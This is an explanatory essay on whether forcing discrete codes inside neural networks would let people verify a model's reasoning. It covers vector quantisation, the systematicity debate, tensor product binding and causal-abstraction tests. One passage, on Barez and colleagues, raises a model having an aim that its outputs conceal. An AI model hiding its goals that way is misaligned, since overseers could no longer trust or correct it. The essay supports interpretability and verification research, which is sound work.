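# Would forcing discrete internal symbols make a model's reasoning verifiable?

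## What discretising a network means and what verification requires

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on examples. Between input and output the network computes further lists of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers stand for. Conventional software is easier to reason about because a programmer can name its variables, list the values they may take and, for some programs, prove that a given fault never occurs. Discretisation forces a network's internal state to take one of finitely many values, in the hope that people can then check the network's reasoning as they would check a program. Whether this works depends on the kind of symbols that training produces and on what people want to prove.

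### Hidden states and why they are hard to read

A network processes its input in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. Researchers call the list at an intermediate point a hidden state, or an activation. A list of $d$ numbers is a vector, which we can picture as a point in $d$-dimensional space, just as two numbers give a point on a plane. The hidden states of large language models contain thousands of numbers.

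Suppose a tiny network describes objects with two numbers, the first for how red the object is and the second for how round. A red object that is not round sits at (1, 0), and a round one that is not red at (0, 1). Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves the red object to (0.71, 0.71) and the round one to (−0.71, 0.71). The next layer can undo the rotation with its own weights, so the network computes the same thing as before, but each number now mixes redness with roundness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, explains that no operation in the main channel of a transformer, the design behind most language models, singles out the individual axes, and that rotating them preserves the relevant computation. The result is a distributed representation, in which each unit helps represent many things and each thing involves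 many units.

Crowding makes matters worse. In the usual simplified model, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out, a hidden state is a weighted sum of directions,

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $f_i$ measures how strongly some property of the input is present and $w_i$ is the direction that stands for that property. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. A network that wants to store three properties there can space them 120 degrees apart, but then a reading taken along the first direction comes out at −0.5 when only the second property is present. If most properties are absent most of the time, a suitable non-linear readout can suppress this interference, so the packing can pay off. The name for it is superposition. Barez and colleagues still count superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since other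 mechanisms can also produce neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. For someone trying to read the network, the practical trouble is the same either way.

Continuous features also make a network harder to inspect, because every feature is always active to some degree (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023, *Codebook Features*). An inspector therefore cannot safely ignore small values.

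### Replacing a vector with a code

The most common way to discretise a hidden state is vector quantisation, which engineers first developed for data compression. Take a plane and fix three points on it, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1). Each point is a code and the set of them is the codebook. Suppose the network produces the activation (0.8, 0.3). Its squared distance is 0.13 from A, 1.13 from B and 4.93 from C. A is the nearest, so the network discards (0.8, 0.3) and passes on (1, 0). In symbols, with $z$ for the activation and $e_j$ for the codes,

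$$z_q = e_k, \quad k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert.$$

The activation (0.6, 0.5) also becomes A, so later layers receive the same label for it as for the first activation. The activation (0.4, 0.6) becomes B. The network passes only one of three labels beyond this point.

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, built this step into an image model. An encoder network compresses the picture, the codebook quantises the result, and a decoder network reconstructs the picture from the codes alone. For images of 128 by 128 pixels they used a grid of 32 by 32 positions, each holding one of 512 codes, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. On a standard set of small images their model needed 4.67 bits per dimension, against 4.51 for a continuous model of the same design (lower is better). Networks can evidently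 work through such a bottleneck at modest cost, and later researchers put codebooks inside language models too.

A codebook can also be used to analyse a network without being part of it. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, converted the hidden states of a trained video model into symbols without changing its weights. The video model never uses those symbols, so a proof about them would apply only to a description of the network. Someone would still have to show that the description matches the network's computation.

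### Training through a hard choice

Networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. A nearest-code lookup leaves the weights before the codebook with no signal to learn from. If the activation moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.81, 0.3), the output is still (1, 0), so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. The choice flips from A to B only where the two numbers are equal, and there the output jumps and has no derivative.

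The straight-through estimator gets round this by ignoring the lookup on the backward pass. The network still uses the chosen code on the forward pass, but the training procedure then passes the gradient from the decoder to the encoder as if the lookup had left the activation unchanged. Suppose the decoder received (1, 0) and would have made a smaller error if the second number had been higher. The procedure adjusts the encoder to raise that number, and over several updates the encoder's activation may move from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.8, 0.9). That point is nearer to B than to A, so the network now picks a different code.

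Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, gave the method its name and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They noted that the estimate is biased. It has the right sign for a single layer of units, but this isn't guaranteed through several layers. Straight-through training still had the lowest test error, 1.39%, of the seven variants they compared on handwritten digits, using a network in which 2,000 on-off units switched other parts in and out.

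The codes need separate treatment because the copied gradient bypasses them. Van den Oord and colleagues added one term to the training objective that pulls each chosen code towards the activations assigned to it, and another that keeps the activations close to their codes. Training still updates only the chosen codes, so those the network rarely picks may fall out of use altogether. *LGQ* (2026) notes that the working vocabulary is then far smaller than the nominal one. *StableVQ* (2026) reports that the copied gradient becomes unreliable when an activation lies far from its code.

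Gumbel-softmax sampling, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, softens the choice itself. The network assigns each option $i$ a probability $\pi_i$. The method adds random noise $g_i$, drawn from a particular distribution (the Gumbel), to $\log \pi_i$. Picking the option with the highest total would give an exact random draw from the probabilities, but picking is again a hard choice. So the method computes a set of weights instead:

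$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

The number $\tau$ is a temperature. If the noisy totals for three options are 2, 1 and 0, then at $\tau = 1$ the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and at $\tau = 0.1$ the first option takes more than 0.9999 of the weight. These weights change smoothly, so gradients exist. Lowering the temperature brings the weights closer to a discrete choice but makes the gradients more erratic. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which introduced the same relaxation independently, notes that the gradients are correct for the softened problem but biased for the discrete one.

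This matters for verification because the blend's weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are continuous numbers, not discrete symbols, and can carry hidden information. Van den Oord and colleagues had this problem when they trained a model from scratch with a different soft-to-hard scheme. The decoder always learned to invert the softened codes, so no quantisation took place. A proof that assumes discrete states applies only to a network that makes hard choices when it runs.

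### Specification and proof

A specification states in a formal language what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving that the system meets its specification for every input or run the specification covers, whereas testing checks only some of them. If the system has finitely many states, one way to do this is model checking, which explores the states systematically.

For neural networks, a specification usually has two parts, a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) gives the example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network that should turn right if another aircraft approaches from the left. The textbook also has a network small enough to verify by hand, which computes $2x + 1$ and then replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the specification is that for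 every $x$ between 0 and 1, the output lies between 1 and 3. The first step maps that range of inputs to the range from 1 to 3, and the second step leaves positive numbers unchanged. This proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, whereas testing $x = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$ would check only those three.

Nobody can write a specification for everything a network does. People train networks to recognise cats because they cannot define mathematically what counts as a picture of a cat. Albarghouthi therefore argues that verification has to aim at particular properties. Even then, a proof depends on a property, a model of the system, assumptions, and a correspondence between the formal object and the system in use (*Accountable partial understanding*, 2026).

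People who talk about verifying an AI system's reasoning may mean quite different things. One is checking a single answer. When OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it included a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can run that check, and The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that people therefore don't have to take the company's word for the mathematics. The check covers only that proof, not anything else the model may produce.

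A broader target is the network's input-output function, as in the aircraft example. The guarantee covers every input in some range but does not determine how the network computes its output. For example, one program may add two numbers by carrying digits and another by looking up stored sums, and both can satisfy the same specification.

The hardest thing to verify is the internal process, the steps by which the network got from input to output. Barez and colleagues argue that some safety questions require evidence about this process, such as whether a model has an aim that its outputs conceal, or whether it lacks a dangerous capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The model's own account is a poor substitute for this evidence. *AI and World Models* (2026) says that a system can solve a problem and still be unable to describe reliably how it did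 so, though it recommends having AI systems write formal proofs for an independent checker. Discretisation is mainly proposed as a way to verify the internal process, although a finite set of states might also help with proofs about the input-output function.

### Three conditions for verifiable reasoning

Proving something useful about a network's reasoning first requires a finite description that lists the states the network can be in and gives a rule for what follows each one. Discretisation supplies this almost by definition, but every network that runs on a digital computer already has finitely many states, because the machine stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A codebook reduces the number of states, often enormously, but there may still be far too many to list. For example, the grid of 1,024 positions with 512 options each that van den Oord and colleagues used for images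 has $2^{9216}$ possible configurations.

Verification therefore needs compositional structure, so that proofs about parts yield a proof about the whole. Albarghouthi traces this style of proof to Alan Turing, who in 1949 verified a program for computing factorials by proving a small result for each instruction and then combining the results. Engineers use a version that *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component has an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption does. A car's vision system might guarantee that its distance estimates are off by at most one metre, and the braking system might guarantee a timely stop if the estimates are that accurate. The vision system's guarantee satisfies the braking system's assumption, so the car stops in time.

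Current methods can apply this reasoning to the system around a network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), for instance, uses a specialised solver for the network, which it treats as a single part, and proves properties of the rest of the system separately. For the same reasoning to work inside the network, discretisation would have to supply usable parts there.

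A finite description does not guarantee such parts. A network could track ten on-off switches with a single code from a codebook of 1,024, one code per arrangement, numbered in no particular order. That description is finite and complete, but no part of the code corresponds to switch 3, so the only way to prove that flipping switch 3 leaves switch 7 alone is to check all 1,024 entries in the table. Adding an eleventh switch would mean starting again with 2,048. If the network instead used a separate on-off code for each switch and updated each code by its own rule, the proof would take a line or two and would still hold if an eleventh switch were added. But training could also produce ten on-off codes that each depend on several switches, which would reproduce in discrete form the mixing that made the rotated hidden state hard to read.

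The remaining condition is grounding, which means that the symbols in the proof must stand for the things the specification is about. Suppose a delivery robot's vision network outputs one of two codes. Its engineers observe that code 1 appears when something blocks the path, label it "obstacle", and prove that the robot brakes whenever code 1 is active. But most of the training pictures with obstacles were taken at dusk, and code 1 actually responds to dim light. At noon the robot drives into a crate, even though the proof is correct and the description has only two states and one rule. Liu writes of quantised video that a symbol with the index 5 "has no intrinsic meaning", and that one has to find out which physical conditions consistently produce it. Proof-based plans for AI safety such as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) also depend on grounding, because they state many of their safety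 requirements in terms of a model of the world outside the system.

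## The systematicity argument and what it says about symbols

The idea that internal states need usable parts comes from an older dispute about the human mind. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the view that networks of simple interconnected units are good models of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, replied that thinking requires structured symbols and that the connectionist networks of the time had none. They were writing about psychology and weren't concerned with verifying machines, but they had to say exactly what a system of symbols needs, and they settled on structure rather than discreteness.

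### Constituents, and operations that use them

Fodor and Pylyshyn call a system Classical if it meets two conditions. First, its representations have a combinatorial structure. Some are atomic, others contain further representations as constituents, and the meaning of a whole depends on what its constituents mean and how they are arranged. Second, its operations are sensitive to that structure, applying to a representation because of its form.

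They compare two tiny machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The same rule lets it infer "A or B" from "(A or B) and (C or D)". The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for "A", and activity in the first excites the second. It reaches the same conclusion, but the node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A", and inferring C from "C and D" would require more nodes and another connection.

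Spreading a representation over many units does not give it constituents, because a pattern across a thousand units may still work as a single unanalysed token. Building it from a bundle of features doesn't give it constituents either. A network might represent a cup partly by a feature for having a handle, but Fodor and Pylyshyn say that this feature relates to "cup" as "unmarried man" relates to "bachelor". The feature helps define the concept but isn't part of it in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary".

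### Four arguments and a dilemma

Fodor and Pylyshyn give four arguments that minds have such constituents. One, productivity, is that people seem able to understand indefinitely many sentences, and a finite brain could do this if it had a stock of parts and rules it could reapply to their own results. Connectionists replied that people lack this unlimited ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute that failure to limited memory, but they don't rely on productivity to make their case.

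The systematicity argument needs a weaker premise. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". This would be surprising if people learned a language from a phrase book, because a learner can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that it is raining. We would expect it if the two sentences have the same parts and the mind builds both by the same rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to thought, including animal thought. They doubt that any animal can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but cannot learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

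Compositionality adds that a part must contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This argument works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Similarly, a proof about a network's codes could be formally valid and still fail because a code's meaning changed between two steps.

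The remaining argument concerns inference. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". If each premise were an atomic node, a mind could draw the conclusion from the premise with two names but not from the one with three.

The systematicity argument assumes that thought is systematic, which some critics denied. McLaughlin (2009) defends the assumption against them in *Systematicity redux*. Whether human thought is systematic matters less for verification, because an engineer would want a network to be systematic either way.

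The arguments lead to a dilemma for connectionists. If a network's representations have no constituents, nothing in its design guarantees systematicity. A connectionist could stipulate that every network able to represent "a is larger than b" can also represent "b is larger than a", but would still have to explain the mechanism that makes this so. If the network does have constituents and operations that use them, it implements a Classical system, and connectionism is a theory of the mind's hardware rather than a rival theory of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to such networks, and "mere implementation" was a criticism only of connectionism as psychology. For someone trying to verify a network, it would be an advantage if the network implemented a symbol system, because the proof could then be about the symbols.

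### A discrete code with no parts

Suppose a network has to represent sentences such as "John loves Mary", using $n$ names and $m$ verbs. It could have one atomic code for each sentence, such as 4,071 for "John loves Mary" and 88 for "Mary loves John". With $n$ choices for the subject, $m$ for the verb and $n$ for the object, the codebook needs $n^2m$ entries. This scheme is perfectly discrete, and every code has one definite meaning. But the codebook, like a phrase book, is a list in Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms. Any collection of items can make up a list, so the presence of code 4,071 gives no reason to expect code 88.

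Alternatively, the network could have three slots, one for the agent (who does the loving), one for the verb and one for the patient (whom the agent loves). Each slot holds a code from a shared codebook with $n + m$ entries. The network can still represent all $n^2m$ sentences, but it builds them by combining codes, and John has the same code whether he is the agent or the patient.

Some connectionists proposed an intermediate scheme, with one feature for John as agent and a different one for John as patient. This takes $2n + m$ features, hardly more than the slots need.

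| Scheme | Codes needed | With 1,000 names and 100 verbs | Extra codes for one new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atomic code per sentence | $n^2m$ | 100,000,000 | 200,100 |
| One code per name in each role | $2n + m$ | 2,100 | 2 |
| Shared codes in slots | $n + m$ | 1,100 | 1 |

Fodor and Pylyshyn find two faults with the scheme in the middle row. "John as agent" is an atomic feature, so it is no more related to "John as patient" than to "has a handle", and what the network learns about one need not carry over to the other. The scheme also fails when someone believes two things at once, because "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would distinguish them, but the number of features would then rise towards the number of sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn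 cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

The number of codes is only part of the problem, because a network must also draw inferences from them. Suppose one of the verbs is "is married to", and the network must infer "Mary is married to John" from "John is married to Mary". With atomic codes, we would have to check a million entries, one for every pair of names, as with the ten switches packed into a single code, whereas slots need only one rule that exchanges the agent and the patient.

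So a network can be entirely discrete and have none of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn require. They also point out that a Classical system can contain continuous quantities, since which rule it applies may depend on continuous magnitudes, as in expert systems that weight their rules by probability.

### Structure in a sum of vectors

Fodor and Pylyshyn said very little about representations that share units. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, traces their whole treatment to one sentence in a footnote, which in effect assumes that different representations occupy different groups of units. If "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are instead two patterns over the same units, then a network that can hold one pattern already has the units it needs for the other. Whether it can produce and use the right pattern is still open, and Lormand calls this a programming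 problem.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offered a general way to arrange such patterns, in work that began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the agent role and Mary the patient role. Every filler has a vector $f_i$ and every role a vector $r_i$, and the representation of the whole structure is

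$$s = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i.$$

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies each number in one vector by each number in the other to give a grid of numbers. The sum adds the grids for all the filler-role pairs entry by entry.

To see this at work, let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), let the agent role be (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1), and leave out the verb, which is the same throughout. Binding John to the agent role and Mary to the patient role gives

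$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same calculation for "Mary loves John" gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two sentences have different representations, although they use the same four units and none of these units belongs to John or to Mary.

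The network recovers the agent by multiplying the grid by an unbinding vector, (0.5, 0.5), which is the agent role divided by its squared length. The top row of the first grid gives 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1, and the bottom row gives 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. The result, (1, 1), is the vector for John. Multiplying the second grid by the same unbinding vector gives (1, −1), the vector for Mary.

This was easy because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the patient role were (1, 0) instead, unbinding with (0.5, 0.5) would return John plus half of Mary, or (1.5, 0.5). The vector (0, 1) would still recover John exactly, because it gives 1 when multiplied by the agent role and 0 when multiplied by the patient role. Smolensky proves that exact unbinding vectors exist whenever each role has a single filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the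 others. Three roles cannot be independent in two dimensions, so adding a third would cause some fillers to mix when unbound. Larger structures therefore need more units, or there will be some interference.

The scheme also has trouble representing two sentences at once. Adding the grids for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sally" gives the same total as adding those for "John loves Sally" and "Bill loves Mary", a problem much like the one Fodor and Pylyshyn raised. Smolensky notes the problem for pairs of letters and shows that it goes away if the roles depend on context. John would then fill the role of loving Mary, not just the role of loving someone. The same operation can build this role, which is itself a structure, but the grid then becomes a cube of numbers and needs many more units.

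The formula also covers discrete codes. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every filler gets its own block of units and the result is a set of slots. If the filler vectors also have this form, there is one unit for each name in each role. Smolensky criticises this arrangement in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* because most of the units are inactive at any given time. The same filler-and-role structure can therefore exist in a discrete or a continuous network.

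### Whether the parts have to be there

Neither John's pattern nor Mary's appears in the grid for "John loves Mary". *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* (van Gelder, 1989) uses this fact to defend connectionism. In what van Gelder calls concatenative schemes, a whole literally contains its parts, as the written formula "P&Q" contains the letter P. Functional schemes require only general and reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and recovering the parts from the whole.

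Van Gelder's example of a functional scheme is Gödel numbering, which logicians use to encode formulas as numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number $2^3 \times 3^5 = 1944$. Factorising 1944 recovers the exponents 3 and 5, but neither digit appears in the numeral. Van Gelder argued that connectionist networks could have such compositional representations without being Classical, and so escape the dilemma.

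Fodor and McLaughlin's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991) rejected this response. Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997) quotes their definition, under which one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it is present whenever the other is. The constituents of a tensor product are absent from it, and what is absent cannot cause anything, so Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that a network's processing could not be sensitive to those constituents.

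They were right that being able to recover the parts is not enough. With a big enough table, an observer could recover John, loving and Mary even from the atomic code 4,071, but nobody would conclude that the network uses them. Van Gelder's demand for a general procedure excludes some such cases, but the network does not necessarily run a procedure just because an observer can.

It doesn't follow that processing can use only parts that are physically present. Take the grid for "John is married to Mary", again without the verb, and reverse the signs in its right-hand column:

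$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\rightarrow\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The result is the grid for "Mary is married to John". The operation swaps the agent role (1, 1) and the patient role (1, −1) whatever the fillers are, which proves that it works for every pair of names, including names the network has not yet processed. The network never reconstructs John's pattern along the way, and all of its numbers can vary continuously. I chose these vectors to make the arithmetic work, and training might not produce anything this tidy.

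Lormand argues that networks with such compressed codes usually have to unpack them before drawing inferences. A system that stores the belief that a cup contains coffee and white sugar must regenerate separate symbols for the cup, the coffee and the sugar before it can plan breakfast, and it is then using structured symbols. The marriage example shows that some inferences need no unpacking. Lormand's argument is stronger when the next step depends on who or what fills a role, because the network must then extract something about the filler.

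Aydede thinks both sides attached too much importance to the question. On his account, a system that meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions is Classical however it meets them, and whether its parts sit side by side is a detail of implementation. He left open whether a network could get fully structure-sensitive processing without explicit parts. In 1994, *On being systematically connectionist* had also found it unclear whether the models built in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn met their challenge.

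### What the parts of a code must do

Later critics argued that Classical systems need not be systematic either. For example, a grammar could allow only John and Bill as agents and only Mary and Sally as patients. It would have constituents and rules that apply to them by their form, but it would generate "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation of systematicity relies heavily on the assumption that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical category. Constituents make systematicity possible and easy to achieve, but whether a system is systematic depends on its particular rules.

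A codebook does not reveal the rules a discretised network follows. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a Classical machine must have explicit symbols but may have its program wired in. A network with a codebook is in a similar position at best. An inspector can list its codes, but how the network uses them is still encoded in its continuous weights.

Two networks could store "John is married to Mary" as the same three codes in three slots, but infer "Mary is married to John" in different ways. The first swaps the contents of the agent and patient slots, while the second looks up the whole triple in a table with a million entries. If the table is correct, their outputs are identical. Only the first network meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's second condition, because only its processing depends on the parts. The table could contain one wrong entry, and proving the other 999,999 correct would not reveal it.

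An experimenter can test for the difference by intervening. Replacing John's code with Bill's in the agent slot should change the patient in the conclusion from John to Bill and leave everything else unchanged, whoever the other spouse is. If this works for a sample of names, it is evidence that the parts drive the processing. A proof requires examining the wiring. If the conclusion's patient slot receives input only from the premise's agent slot, then checking that the connection copies each of the 1,000 codes correctly proves the result for all million pairs.

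## Whether a label on an internal state carries meaning

Checking the connection between two slots can prove that a network copies code 212 from one to the other, but not that code 212 stands for John. Somebody gave the code that label, and a sceptic about discretisation can ask whether such labels correspond to anything in the computation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that the labels connectionists wrote beside the nodes in their diagrams play no role in running the network. Changing a label doesn't change the network's transitions. A Classical machine does depend on its symbols, so replacing an expression on its tape with another, even one that means the same, may change the steps the machine takes.

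However, the names in a Classical program can be just as empty. McDermott criticized AI researchers for this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage, quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, about names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL" for pieces of code. McDermott says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He recommends calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding.

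### Random strings for sprinklers and rain

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth turned this complaint into an argument about interpretability. He starts from a textbook causal model in which the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The variable names make the model look easy to understand, but they play no part in its equations. The same equations could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, the model's content doesn't change, and we have to work out what each variable tracks in the world. Someone who finds a neuron in a network and wonders whether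 it detects trees has the same task. Wentworth concludes that logical and probabilistic models are no more interpretable than neural networks.

A reviewer of the post accepts the argument but finds the title too strong, because a model's size also affects how easy it is to understand. A model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a network that needs five thousand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable, and being a thousand times smaller hardly helps. A discretised network can be small in one respect and large in another, with 512 codes but millions of weights.

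Commenters objected that people who build a model by hand constrain what its symbols can mean. In a conventional program, "season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. If training adjusts the whole system at once to improve its accuracy, other evidence may override the sensor, making it hard to say what "sprinkler" tracks. Wentworth replied that variables in hand-written programs also stop matching their names, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind, but agreed that the problem is much worse in systems that nobody wrote by hand. This includes discretised networks, because training determines what each of their codes responds to.

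The commenters also pointed out that some understanding doesn't need labels. An engineer might recognise that part of a network computes a Fourier transform, a standard operation in signal processing, and replace it with a library routine without knowing what the signals represent. So a description of a network can be right about how the parts interact and leave open what they stand for. Researchers can directly test whether it is right about the interactions.

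### Swapping internal states

If we label an internal state "sum of the first two numbers", we predict that it plays that role in the calculation. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes how to test such predictions. Suppose a network receives three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and outputs their total, and we suspect that it first computes $x + y$ and then adds $z$.

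We first write this hypothesis as a small causal model, with one variable for $x + y$ and another for $z$. We then guess where the network stores each variable, say $x + y$ at location $L_1$, and test the guess with an interchange intervention. We run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the state at $L_1$. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the state at $L_1$ with the recorded one. If $L_1$ holds $x + y$, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If $L_1$ held only $x$, we would get 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the whole total, we would get 15.

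When the network and the causal model agree under every such swap, and under the corresponding swaps for $z$, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million pairs to swap between, and a computer could check them all. For a language model, researchers can only test a sample of swaps. They report the share that give the predicted answer, which they call the interchange intervention accuracy.

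Interchange interventions are a stricter test than probing, in which researchers train a small separate model to predict some property from a network's hidden state. A probe may find information that the network never uses. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied interchange interventions to two networks that judged the logical relation between paired sentences with several quantifiers and negations. One, built on the language model BERT, scored 88% and partly matched a tree-shaped model of the logic. The other, an older recurrent design, scored 46% and showed no such structure.

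The example assumed that $x + y$ has a location of its own. In a distributed representation it usually doesn't, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the hidden state in new coordinates. They swap one of the new coordinates and then convert back. For the rotated red and round objects, the map would turn the plane back by 45 degrees. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Earlier work looked for groups of neurons that held the result for each pair and found none, but a rotation was enough to reveal those results.

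### When the map does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the alignment map to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some limit the test is empty, because any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
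- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states, so no information about the input disappears.
- For every possible output, every layer has some hidden state that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. Suppose the adding network is meant to implement an algorithm that computes $y + z$ first. Swapping this sum from (0, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3) should give 14 + 1 = 15. Since every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complex map can identify both inputs from their states and compute the answer, 15. Since some hidden state produces 15, the map can supply that state. The network then passes the test even though the map did the addition, which Sutter and colleagues call a form of extreme overfitting.

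They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They first tested the task with two pairs, using lists of four numbers as the objects and a small three-layer network. With rotations as maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for algorithms that compare the pairs separately, which might suggest that the comparisons are no longer stored there. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

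The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm under test stores whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses that order to choose the answer. Of the language models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. But non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the models of 31 million and 70 million parameters, and reached 100% on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start.

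The maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences did not occur in the training sentences. In the first task, accuracy for an algorithm that stores the whole first object stayed at about 50%, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists.

One could allow only linear maps, which did track the model's own progress much more closely on the sentences with names. But this assumes that networks store their variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position, which a linear map would miss. Researchers who restrict the map to avoid finding structure that isn't there may therefore overlook real structure.

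Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to an older philosophical dispute, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely. They accept that a network implements every algorithm in this loose sense, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations should also be able to solve it with shapes and arrows. This is a reasonable standard for science, and the failure on unfamiliar names shows that it can expose a bad map. It is not enough for verification, because it still relies on testing. A proof that relied on a very complex map would also have to cover the map, which might contain much of the computation.

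### Features that pass the test by accident

Restricting the map doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

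Suppose the first number in a state is a gender neuron that doesn't affect the output, and the second is the verb direction, where positive values produce "are" and negative values produce "is". "The man" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman" gives (3, −1), so both correctly lead to "is". If we rotate the axes and treat the diagonal as the feature, its value is the average of the two numbers, which is −2 for the man and 1 for the woman. Swapping the woman's value into the man's state raises both numbers by 3 and gives (0, 2), so the model writes "are". The model then appears to choose between "is" and "are" by gender, but the intervention created that path from gender to verb, which the original model doesn't have.

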